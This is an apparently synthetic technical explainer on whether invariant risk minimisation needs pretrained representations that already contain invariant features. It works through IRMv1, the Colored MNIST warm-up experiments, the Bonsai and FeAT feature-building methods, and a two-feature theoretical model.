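# Does invariant risk minimisation help only when the pretrained representation already contains the invariant features?

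## What invariant risk minimisation does and what it means to contain a feature

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training machine-learning models, usually neural networks, on data from several sources. It penalises a model for relying on patterns whose strength differs between sources, in the hope that the remaining patterns will also hold in sources not used in training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method, and a family of similar methods followed. Researchers usually train the network in the ordinary way before adding the penalty, and the final result depends heavily on that earlier training. One possible explanation is that IRM cannot find reliable patterns by itself and only strengthens those the network learned during the earlier training.

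Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a network trained to tell cows from camels in labelled photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel". It then mislabels a cow on a beach, which almost anyone would recognise.

Ordinary training does not prevent this. Its standard form, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the training data pooled together, and in that pool the colour of the ground predicts the label very well. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. Each country's photographs form an environment, which is one of several training datasets for the same task, gathered under different conditions. Grass predicts "cow" in both environments,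 but the strength of the link changes, so grass is a spurious feature. The link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same, so shape is an invariant feature.

Pooling the pictures from the two countries removes the record of which country each came from. Without that record, nothing in the data shows that grass is the less reliable of the two features. If the proportion were 85% in both countries, the record would not show this either. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text classifiers, states explicitly that the method depends on this variation between environments. The measure of success is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from an environment absent from training.

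### From the IRM objective to IRMv1

Cut the network in two. The first part, $\Phi$, turns an input into a representation, a vector of features. The second part, $w$, is a classifier that turns the representation into a prediction. Write $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ for the average loss of the two together in environment $e$. The IRM objective is then

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

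The sum is the ordinary training error. The constraint allows only those pairs in which $w$ is the best possible classifier for the features $\Phi$ in each environment taken alone. If $\Phi$ encodes the colour of the ground, the best classifier for the second country gives grass more weight than the best classifier for the first, so no single $w$ is best in both and the constraint excludes that representation. If $\Phi$ encodes shape, the same $w$ is best in both countries. For the usual losses (squared error, cross-entropy), the constraint means that wherever two environments produce the same feature values, the expected label given those values is the same.

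This is a two-level problem because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Solving these inner minimisations for every environment at every training step is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived an approximation, IRMv1.

They first turned the constraint into a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The obvious measure is the distance between $w$ and that environment's best classifier, but this can grow as the representation improves. Suppose the representation includes a spurious variable scaled by a factor $c$, which should be zero. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on that variable, so the distance grows without bound. A better measure is the squared length of the gradient of $R^e$ with respect to $w$, since the gradient is zero at a minimum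 of the loss. It is smooth in $c$ and reaches its minimum at $c=0$.

A loophole remains. Halving every feature and doubling every weight in $w$ leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the penalty, and by shrinking the features further and further one can bring the penalty close to zero without making anything invariant. The remedy is to hold $w$ constant. This costs nothing, since $\Phi$ can absorb whatever $w$ would have done, and for linear predictors the authors prove that a single number is enough. They set it to 1:

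$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is now the entire network, including the final layer, and its output is the prediction. The "dummy" classifier $w$ is not trained and is there only so that we can differentiate with respect to it. The penalty for an environment is positive if multiplying all of the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in that environment. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM, and increasing $\lambda$ gives invariance more weight relative to accuracy on the training data.

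The gradient of the IRMv1 penalty reaches every layer, so in principle training could build new features as well as reweight old ones. But a network that always outputs zero has no penalty, because scaling zero leaves it unchanged, and only the ordinary loss term counts against it. The objective is also non-convex even for linear predictors, and Arjovsky and colleagues warned that this makes it sensitive to initialisation.

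### A regression with two noise levels

Their smallest example has three variables, and one can work it by hand. In each environment, with noise variance $\sigma^2$,

$$X_1\sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$. Least-squares regression on each possible set of inputs gives the following coefficients and mean squared errors.

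| Inputs used | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=20$ | Error at 10 | Error at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is also by far the least accurate. ERM on an equal mixture of the two datasets gives $0.0625\,X_1+0.9375\,X_2$, which relies almost entirely on the spurious variable and fits the training data best. In a new environment where something sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, this pooled rule predicts about 937,500, while the rule $\hat Y=X_1$ performs exactly as before.

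For squared error, the slope of the loss at $w=1$ is twice the average of $\Phi(\Phi-Y)$. The pooled rule has a slope of about $+0.59$ in the quieter environment, where slightly smaller predictions would do better, and $-0.59$ in the noisier one, where slightly larger predictions would. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM stops at this rule. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding, so they no longer cancel and the penalty is about 0.69. For $\hat Y=X_1$ the slope is zero in both environments. The only other linear rule with that property always predicts zero, and its training error is twice as large.

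The invariant rule has a summed training error of 30, compared with 1.9 for the pooled rule, so its total under IRMv1 is lower only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. Penalty weights that work tend to be large.

In this example $X_1$ and $X_2$ are separate inputs, so IRM only has to drop one of them. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a harder version, in which the learner sees only a linear mixture of the invariant and spurious variables, given enough sufficiently different environments. They had no such proof for nonlinear networks. In a photograph, shape is not a separate input, and a network has to compute it from the pixels before any method can rely on it.

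### How the question arose

IRM descends from invariant causal prediction, a method that only selects among the variables it is given. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced it in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016). It relies on the fact that the distribution of a target, given its direct causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on variables other than the target. The method takes a list of measured variables, such as the activity levels of genes, tests whether each subset has the same relation to the target in every environment, and keeps the variables common to all subsets that pass.

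Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the same for inputs like pixels, where no single input is a plausible cause of the label, so they added a learned $\Phi$. They write that IRM must "recover and filter" the hidden variables. Filtering means reweighting features the network already has (selection), and recovering means creating features it lacked (discovery). Invariant causal prediction did not attempt discovery.

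Members of the group that proposed IRM later raised doubts about whether it recovers invariant features. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) found that the results of IRMv1 and eight related methods depended heavily on how long the network had first trained with plain ERM. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked "whether IRMv1 learns new features or simply amplifies the already learned ERM features", and answered with a proof for a small network. Lopez-Paz, a co-author of the original IRM paper, conceded in his essay *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026) that there had been limited evidence for IRM as a superior alternative to ERM. He attributes this partly to labels, which each carry only a few bits of information, not enough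 to identify an invariant mechanism.

### What "contains the feature" can mean

Whether IRM needs a representation that already contains the invariant features depends on what "contains" means, and the literature supports at least three readings.

The weakest sense is that the information is *present*, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the feature from the representation. By this standard, the raw pixels of a photograph contain the shape of the cow. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, build presence into their theoretical model by assuming that no two settings of the hidden variables produce the same observation, so a perfect decoder must exist. Presence is too weak a standard to be much use here, since any network that has not discarded information would meet it. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about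 their own method for building features, noting that a feature extractor that merely copied its input would satisfy the training criterion perfectly but be useless.

A stronger reading is that the feature is *linearly decodable*. To test this, one freezes the representation, fits a linear classifier (a probe) to it, and checks how well the probe predicts the feature on new data. This reading suits IRM because the final layer of most networks is linear, so refitting that layer is enough to use a linearly decodable feature. Chen and colleagues measure invariant features this way, by fitting a new classifier on data without the spurious correlation.

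That last condition is essential. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to read out the target object's position. If the target was a red mug in every training example, the probe may have learned only to locate red mugs. Similarly, a probe for "cow shape" fitted on photographs of cows in pasture may be detecting grass instead.

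Probes can also miss information that a representation contains if they define a feature differently from how the model encodes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

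A successful probe is ambiguous evidence, because a sufficiently wide layer of random features allows a linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) concludes that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a network represents something linearly, and that structure an accurate probe does not capture may still govern behaviour out of distribution. This is less of a problem for IRM, because a final layer can use any readout that keeps working in a new environment, however the network came to permit it.

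In the strongest sense, a representation contains a feature only if the feature is *in use*, meaning that the network's present output depends on it. Decodability does not establish this, because a representation can carry information that later computation never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes such information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. For example, shape might be perfectly decodable from a cow classifier's representation while the classifier's final layer puts nearly all its weight on green. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as shifting the representation along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as it should.

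These readings make the difference between selection and discovery measurable. Selection brings into use a feature that is already decodable from the representation but hardly used. Discovery makes a feature decodable from the representation when it was previously present in the input but not decodable. The claim that IRM "only amplifies" means that it selects features but never discovers them. Decodability is a matter of degree, so if a probe decodes a feature with 60% accuracy where 95% is possible, IRM could both increase the feature's use and make it more decodable.

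### Two kinds of earlier training, two claims

"Pretraining" refers to two things in this literature. One is a warm-up, a period of ERM on the task's own training data before the invariance penalty is applied. Zhang and colleagues note that this amounts to temporarily switching off the penalty, and that it is comparable to the annealing schedules most authors use, which keep $\lambda$ low early in training and raise it later. So an IRM run described as starting from scratch may well include a warm-up under another name. A warm-up adds no new data, so ERM learns all its features from the same photographs in which grass predicts cows.

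The other is large-scale pretraining on a different and much bigger dataset, such as ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or images and text from the web. Such data may include plenty of cows on beaches, and it can supply features that a model would never learn from the task's own data. But a large dataset does not guarantee that the model will learn the features it needs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, on large subsets of such data containing only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. Its ability to generalise to the missing kind of image fell to roughly that of models trained on ImageNet.

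If IRM succeeds after only an ERM warm-up, then ERM and IRM together extracted the invariant feature from the task's own data. If it succeeds only on a network pretrained on the web, the feature may have come from the pretraining data, and IRM could have done as little as change the final layer.

The title question also contains two claims. The necessity claim is that IRM can help only if the representation it starts from already contains the invariant features. One network that lacked those features and acquired them through IRM would refute this claim. The sufficiency claim is that IRM helps whenever the features are present. It would be refuted by one representation that has decodable invariant features but on which IRM doesn't help. In both claims, "help" has to mean higher OOD accuracy than ERM reaches from the same starting point. Otherwise, gains from good features that any method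 could have used would be wrongly attributed to IRM.

IRM's failure from a random start is weaker evidence than it seems that the representation must already contain the invariant features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rich starting representation might help both by biasing the network towards useful features and by giving the optimiser a good place to begin. A heavy penalty on an untrained network may therefore fail because the optimisation stalls, even if IRM could build features under gentler conditions. Freezing the representation helps to separate these effects, because IRM can then only select among existing features. If it does as well this way as when it can change every layer, discovering new features contributed nothing to the result. To show discovery, one would have to measure how decodable the invariant feature is before and after applying the penalty, and find that decodability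 increased more than it would have with further ERM.

Earlier work had already cast doubt on whether containing the invariant features is sufficient for IRM to help. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, the invariant features are always recoverable, but in its linear version IRM still relies on non-invariant features when there are too few environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* identifies another source of failure in the step from IRM to IRMv1. The linear form of the constraint is so much weaker than the full one that the result can generalise worse than ERM, even on very simple problems.

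## Colored MNIST trained from different starting points

Much of the evidence on how IRM depends on its starting point comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues built to test their method. MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST, each digit is red or green, and during training the colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. The networks have only three or four layers, so researchers have been able to rerun the experiment from many starting points.

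### The task and the first results

Colored MNIST labels each digit 0 if it is below 5 and 1 otherwise, then flips that label with probability 25%. The network has to predict the final label. Digits with a final label of 0 are coloured green and those with a final label of 1 red, but the colours are swapped in 10% of cases in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

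Shape therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and no invariant rule can score higher. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so a rule based on colour alone scores 85% on the pooled training data but only 10% at test.

Learning shape nevertheless lowers the ERM loss. Colour and shape err independently given the label, so the best predictor for the pooled data adds their log-odds, which are $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$ for colour and $\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx 1.10$ for shape. The predicted class follows colour whenever the two disagree, so shape lowers the loss only by improving the prediction's confidence. An ideal ERM model would therefore represent shape quite strongly and still have 10% test accuracy.

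In the original experiment, averaged over ten runs, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Its training accuracy was above 85%, so the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, while an oracle that saw only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM's four-point drop between training and test suggests that colour still had some influence. Arjovsky and colleagues' plots show that the model was close to invariant but fell short for its most confident predictions. They suspected the cause was too few training examples in that range.

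### The penalty schedule is a warm-up

In *Fishr* (2021), Ramé, Dancette and Cord list the original settings, which they reused for a related method. Training lasts 501 epochs. The penalty weight $\lambda$ stays low until epoch 190 and then jumps to about 91,257. A random search over 50 trials produced these numbers.

A low $\lambda$ has little effect on training. The ideal ERM rule above has log-odds of 1.73 for colour and 1.10 for shape. The slope of its loss with respect to the scale of its outputs is about $-0.058$ in the 90% environment, where scaling up would lower the loss, and $+0.058$ in the 80% environment, where scaling down would lower it. The squares of these slopes add up to a penalty of 0.0067, while the ordinary loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.71. At $\lambda=1$ the penalty would be about one per cent of the total, and the network would train almost exactly as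 under ERM. At $\lambda=91{,}257$ the weighted penalty for the same rule would be about 600. The rule that uses only shape has a loss of 1.12 and no penalty, so its total is lower than the ERM rule's once $\lambda$ passes about 62.

So the 2019 result, which looks like training from scratch, came from a network that had already trained for 190 epochs with near-ERM. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), Krueger and colleagues penalise differences in loss between environments. They also treat the schedule as critical, and raise the penalty weight after about 100 epochs.

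### What happens without one

Zhang and colleagues trained the original network with nine methods, including IRMv1, after a warm-up of 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of plain ERM, and tried five penalty weights for each. With no warm-up, so that training began from a random initialisation, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. With a warm-up, the better methods worked, but erratically, and too long a warm-up could lower accuracy by more than 20 points.

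IRMv1's best accuracy from a random start was 54.0%, compared with 68.9% after a warm-up and 72.1% for the oracle. Even from a random start, it beat ERM, which scored 27.3%, but it did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 50%. The penalty had kept the network from relying on colour, but the network had not learned much about shape.

Why a heavy penalty should do this is easiest to see in a network that uses shape alone. Let it answer with log-odds of $+a$ or $-a$ according to the digit. The slope that IRMv1 squares is then the same in both environments:

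$$g(a)=a\,\big(\sigma(a)-0.75\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The slope is zero at $a=0$, where the network outputs nothing, and zero again at $a=\ln 3\approx 1.10$, the invariant solution. Between those points the penalty is positive, with a peak of about 0.008 near $a=0.5$. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, the smallest weight that Zhang and colleagues tried for IRMv1, that makes a hill 8 units high. The entire gain in ordinary loss from crossing it is 0.26.

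A freshly initialised network has outputs close to zero, and gradient descent moves downhill, so the network stays on the wrong side. Very little there pushes it to tell digits apart either, because the penalty depends on one number per environment and almost any function with tiny outputs makes that number small. Zhang and colleagues plotted the penalties of three methods on a simplified task with two binary features, and all three were low near zero. Chen and colleagues later proved a version of this for a small convolutional network.

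A warm-up carries the network past the hill. By then the network uses shape at roughly the right strength and only has to stop using colour. But on a straight line from the ideal ERM rule to the invariant one, the penalty still nearly doubles, from 0.0067 to about 0.012, before it falls to zero. Zhang and colleagues saw similar ridges and ravines in their plots and concluded that the effect of the number of warm-up epochs is essentially unpredictable.

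On this account, a random start fails because the optimisation stalls, not because the network lacks the feature. Two further results support this reading. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), Chen and several of the same co-authors found that IRMv1 did better on Colored MNIST when they reset the optimiser after the warm-up. They used Adam, which scales its steps by a running record of past gradients. Resetting it clears that record but leaves the network's features unchanged.

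In *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020), Koyama and Yamaguchi found that IRM worked with the original network only if $\lambda$ jumped within a certain window, at around epoch 200 to 300. With batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activations to a standard spread, IRM worked without any jump, so a separate warm-up is not strictly necessary on this task. A plausible reason is that the rescaling stops the network from shrinking its activations towards zero.

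The success with batch normalisation refutes the necessity claim only if the untrained network did not already represent shape. It may have, since a digit's shape may be decodable from a wide layer of random features. Zhang and colleagues report no probe of the untrained network. Until someone fits one, both this success and the failures from a random start are weak evidence about whether IRM needs prior features.

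### Settings chosen on the test set

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, for all their figures, they chose the penalty weight, warm-up length and stopping epoch using accuracy on the test set. They say this favours the warm-up runs, which depend most on picking the right number of epochs, so the 68.9% is a best case. Krueger and colleagues likewise mark the Colored MNIST results in their comparison as tuned on the test set, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* chose among settings using validation images with the same colour relation as the test images.

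Validation images from the training environments have the training colours, so a model that relies on colour scores about 85% on them, while a perfectly invariant one scores 75%. Tuning on these images therefore pushes the model towards ERM. Krueger and colleagues also report figures from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare methods under equal conditions. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ERM scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST and IRM scored 51.8%. These scores are comparable with each other but not with the 66.9% from 2019, because DomainBed averages over different choices of test environment. Much of IRM's advantage on this task seems to depend on knowing what the test data look like.

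### Starting from the correct answer

If IRMv1 only needed the right features, it should do well when the network already has them and relies on them. Zhang and colleagues built such a network by training on images without the colour. They then continued training on the coloured images, with the invariance penalty at the largest weight in their search (100,000 for IRMv1).

Test accuracy fell under all six plotted methods as training moved the network back towards relying on colour. The plot omits three other methods, one because it had failed to learn the task and two because their accuracy dropped too quickly.

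This is puzzling because, at $\lambda=100{,}000$, the ideal ERM rule incurs a penalty of more than 600 and the ideal shape rule incurs none, so training should not move the network away from the shape rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either some solutions that use colour also satisfy the penalty, or the penalty is too weak to enforce the constraint. Finite data probably contribute as well. The penalty is computed on the training images, and a network with 390 units in each hidden layer has enough capacity to make it small on those images in particular. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes the same problem as overfitting of the penalty. It tracks a Bayesian variant of IRM and several modified versions over their last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST. All of them reached similarly low training penalties, but their test performance differed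 markedly.

The drift doesn't quite refute the sufficiency claim, because that claim compares IRM with ERM from the same start, and training with ERM would presumably have eroded the model's reliance on shape much faster. But a good score after a warm-up may be temporary, and may appear in the results only because training was stopped at that epoch.

### Two ways to build richer features

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to give the network a broad set of features before applying any invariance penalty. To find those features, their algorithm, Bonsai, repeatedly prevents a network from relying on the features earlier networks found.

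Bonsai begins with discovery rounds. The first trains an ordinary network on all the training data and divides the images into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong. The second starts a fresh network and minimises whichever of the two groups' losses is larger at each step. On Colored MNIST, a first network that follows colour would get 85% of the images right and 15% wrong. Colour would then give the right label for every image in the first group and the wrong label for every image in the second, so the second network couldn't use it to keep both losses down. Shape gives the right label for about 75% of each group, so the second network would have to learn shape instead.

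Zhang and colleagues used two rounds on this task, though more rounds would add more splits. They also give a test for whether a round has found anything new. If a network that can train its own features reaches a lower worst-group loss than any linear classifier can reach on the frozen existing features, it must have learned something that those features did not supply.

The synthesis stage then uses distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of others. Each discovery network labels every training image. A new network, with one shared representation and a separate linear output layer for each discovery network, learns to reproduce all of these labels. Its loss gives the images that every discovery network classified correctly the same total weight as all the rest, so that the small group on which colour fails doesn't have too little influence on training. Because each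 output layer is linear, both colour and shape have to be linearly decodable from the shared representation.

Chen and colleagues' version, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), does the same job in a single network. Its rounds run as follows:

1. Attach a new, randomly initialised linear classifier to the current representation.
2. Train both on the augmentation sets, which hold the examples that earlier rounds got wrong together with the original training data, and minimise the largest loss among them.
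3. At the same time add the losses of the old classifiers on the retention sets, which hold the examples that those classifiers got right. This stops the representation from discarding what it has learned.
4. Sort the training data again by whether the new classifier was right or wrong, add the two parts to the retention and augmentation sets, and repeat.

The final classifier is the average of those from all the rounds. FeAT needs no distillation stage, and it can check its own progress. On Colored MNIST, Chen and colleagues ended it once the accuracy on the training data and the accuracy on the retention set added up to less than 130%. (In their experiments they used a lighter version that keeps only the latest sets.)

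Neither algorithm uses an invariance penalty or requires environment labels. Both search for features that predict well where earlier features fail, whether or not the new features are invariant.

### IRMv1 as a selector

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for each starting point. The ERM columns show accuracy after training from the same start without a penalty.

| Starting representation | ERM, Zhang and colleagues | IRMv1, Zhang and colleagues | ERM, Chen and colleagues | IRMv1, Chen and colleagues |
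|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 | 54.0 | – | – |
| ERM warm-up, features may change | 27.3 | 68.9 | 17.1 | 67.3 |
| ERM warm-up, frozen | – | – | 12.4 | 59.8 |
| Bonsai, features may change | 43.4 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Bonsai, frozen | 35.6 | 69.9 | 11.2 | 70.3 |
| FeAT, frozen | – | – | 17.3 | 70.6 |
| Oracle without colour | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.0 | 72.0 |

The rows with frozen Bonsai and FeAT features are the clearest demonstration in this literature that IRMv1 can select invariant features already present in the representation. Only the final layer is trained, so IRMv1 cannot create new features. ERM relies mainly on colour when trained on the same features, but IRMv1 raises accuracy from 35.6% to 69.9% in one laboratory's runs and from 17.3% to 70.6% in the other's, within about two points of the oracle.

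Chen and colleagues also report that, before IRMv1 is applied, FeAT's first-round classifier scores 11.1% at test and its second-round classifier 70.6%. The second was trained without an invariance penalty but was already as accurate as the one IRMv1 went on to find, so all the feature discovery had happened before IRMv1 was applied. IRMv1 contributed a way to tell the second classifier's features from the first's by comparing environments, although here too the settings were chosen with some help from test-like data.

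IRMv1 also did better with the Bonsai features frozen (69.9%) than when it could adjust them (66.5%). Zhang and colleagues connect this with the drift from the perfect start, since a frozen representation cannot revert to colour. That is probably right, but the frozen run could also train for much longer. Both runs had 25 possible stopping points, which went up to 3,000 epochs for the frozen run and only 48 for the unfrozen one.

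### Does IRMv1 also improve the features?

Chen and colleagues conclude from their theory that invariance penalties rarely learn new features, but one comparison in their own results suggests otherwise. Starting from ERM features, IRMv1 scores 59.8% when those features are frozen and 67.3% when they can change. If IRMv1 could only reweight what ERM had learned, freezing the features should have lowered its score little or not at all.

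However, the frozen features always came from 150 epochs of ERM, while Chen and colleagues tried six warm-up lengths from 0 to 250 epochs for the unfrozen run. Warm-up length alone can change accuracy on this task by 20 points, so some of the 7.5-point gap may come from a better-chosen warm-up. Random variation is a less likely explanation, though the frozen runs varied a good deal (a standard deviation of 4.5 points over ten runs).

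The pattern also doesn't hold across the six other invariance methods that Chen and colleagues ran under the same two conditions. Three also did better with unfrozen features, each by less than three points. The other three did better with frozen features, by about 4, 7 and 11 points, despite the fixed warm-up.

Even if some of IRMv1's gain is real, ERM may already have learned shape to some extent. ERM features mix colour and shape, and a linear layer on top can use shape only as far as it can cancel out the colour. Training that reaches the lower layers can separate the two, which would make shape more decodable. By the definitions used so far, that is a degree of discovery, even if the network already represented shape to some extent. The IRMv1 objective also includes the ordinary loss, so ERM-style learning continues after the warm-up and could account for part of the improvement. It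 seems unlikely to account for all of it, because Chen and colleagues found that longer ERM training made the features on this task much worse.

Chen and colleagues report neither a before-and-after probe for shape on Colored MNIST nor a control run that continued with ERM, so these possibilities remain open. Their numbers give only an upper bound on the gain from letting IRMv1 change the ERM features, which is 7.5 of the 10.8 points gained by going from frozen ERM features to frozen FeAT features. The strict claim that IRMv1 only reweights existing features looks doubtful on this evidence, but the evidence is still consistent with the weaker claim that IRMv1 builds features less well than an algorithm designed for the purpose.

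### When shape is the better predictor

The relative difficulty of the features in Colored MNIST could be a simpler explanation for all of these successes. Colour is the easiest feature to learn, and shape, the invariant feature, is the second easiest. A method that always skipped the easiest feature and learned the next one would therefore succeed without identifying which features are invariant. The second rounds of Bonsai and FeAT both do nearly that.

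Both groups therefore tested a variant in which shape predicts the label better than colour. In Chen and colleagues' version, only 10% of the labels are flipped, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape now contributes 2.20 to the log-odds of the label and colour about 1.24, so an ideal ERM model would predict the label indicated by shape whenever the two disagree.

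Zhang and colleagues compared IRMv1, on frozen Bonsai features, with PI, a published method that targets the second-easiest feature. PI did slightly better on the standard task, with 70.9% against 69.9%. On the variant, PI fell to 51.0%, while IRMv1 reached 80.3% and ERM 71.7%. IRMv1 relied on shape in both cases, so it cannot have been selecting features by how easy they are to learn.

FeAT's rounds show how misleading that order can be. On the variant, its first classifier scored 73.5% at test, its second 17.3% and its third 85.4%. The second round had evidently learned colour. The second classifier was the best on the standard task, so an experimenter who kept only that one would have picked the worst of the three here. IRMv1, given frozen features from all three rounds, scored 82.3%, not far below the best single classifier and the oracle's 86.6%.

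In this variant, too, IRMv1's benefit depended on the starting features. After 500 epochs, ERM alone reached 73.8%, well short of the oracle, even though the training data favoured shape. Applying IRMv1 to those features while they were frozen left the score at 73.8%. On FeAT's features, IRMv1 scored 82.3%, compared with 76.1% for ERM.

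## A two-feature network in which the effect can be proved

The Colored MNIST experiments do not show why a heavy penalty fails from a random start, because nobody measured how well the networks had learned each feature during training. Chen and colleagues analysed a network so simple that one can write an equation for the growth of each feature. Their theorems are the main theoretical support for the view that IRMv1 only amplifies what ERM has already learned.

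### The data and the network

Each example has a label $y$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and an input consisting of two patches:

$$x_1 = y\cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\alpha)\,v_1 + y\cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\beta_e)\,v_2,\qquad x_2=\xi .$$

$\mathrm{Rad}(\delta)$ is a random sign that equals $-1$ with probability $\delta$ and $+1$ otherwise. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. The invariant feature lies along $v_1$ and disagrees with the label at the same rate $\alpha$ in every environment. The spurious feature lies along $v_2$ and disagrees with the label at a rate $\beta_e$ that varies with the environment $e$. The second patch is Gaussian noise perpendicular to both vectors. With $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta_e=0.1$ and $0.2$, this is Colored MNIST without the images, so we call the invariant feature "shape" and the spurious feature "colour".

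The network has one layer of filters $w_{j,r}$, with $j=\pm1$ and $r=1,\dots,m$, and applies each filter to both patches:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=\pm1}\frac{j}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[\psi(w_{j,r}^\top x_1)+\psi(w_{j,r}^\top x_2)\big].$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function. The output weights stay at $\pm1/m$ throughout, so only the filters learn. They start at random values with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and after $t$ steps each one has the form

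$$w_{j,r}(t)=w_{j,r}(0)+j\,\gamma^{inv}_{j,r}(t)\,v_1+j\,\gamma^{spu}_{j,r}(t)\,v_2+\text{noise terms}.$$

The coefficients $\gamma^{inv}$ and $\gamma^{spu}$ measure how far the filter has learned shape and colour.

Several of the results assume $\psi(x)=x$, which makes the network linear. Its output is then a coefficient times shape, plus a coefficient times colour, plus a little noise. Random linear filters preserve both directions of the input, so a linear probe could decode shape from the untrained filters almost perfectly. The coefficients track whether the network uses shape. If IRMv1 fails here, the cause cannot be that the representation lacks the invariant feature.

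### ERM learns both features

Theorem 4.1 covers ERM with the linear activation and two environments. It assumes that both features match the label more often than not, and that colour matches it more often than shape on average, i.e. $\alpha>(\beta_1+\beta_2)/2$. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, small starting weights, little noise and a suitable step size, both coefficients converge and the colour coefficient grows more than the shape coefficient at every step.

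This follows from the update rule. The shape coefficient grows in proportion to the average of $\mathrm{Rad}(\alpha)/(1+e^{y f(x)})$, and the colour coefficient in proportion to the same average with $\mathrm{Rad}(\beta_e)$ in the numerator. While the outputs are near zero, the denominator is close to 2 for every example, so the two rates are proportional to $1-2\alpha=0.5$ and to the average of $1-2\beta_e$, which is 0.7. The colour coefficient therefore initially grows 1.4 times as fast. As the network fits the data, the denominators change and both coefficients grow more slowly, until the weights in the output reach 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour, the log-odds of the ideal ERM rule for Colored MNIST.

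So ERM learns shape as well, even though it relies on colour at test time. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why other researchers got good OOD accuracy by retraining a classifier on an ERM network's features, using data without the spurious correlation.

Chen and colleagues sketch an argument for extending this result to nonlinear activations. It relies on an earlier finding that a two-layer network behaves like a linear model early in training, but they leave part of the derivation to be redone for squared error. *Complexity Matters* (2024) partly fills this gap with a theory that covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and features that are not linear in the input (XOR patterns). In its experiments, the network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The network did not forget the spurious feature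 even after it had fully learned the core one, which is consistent with the two features existing side by side.

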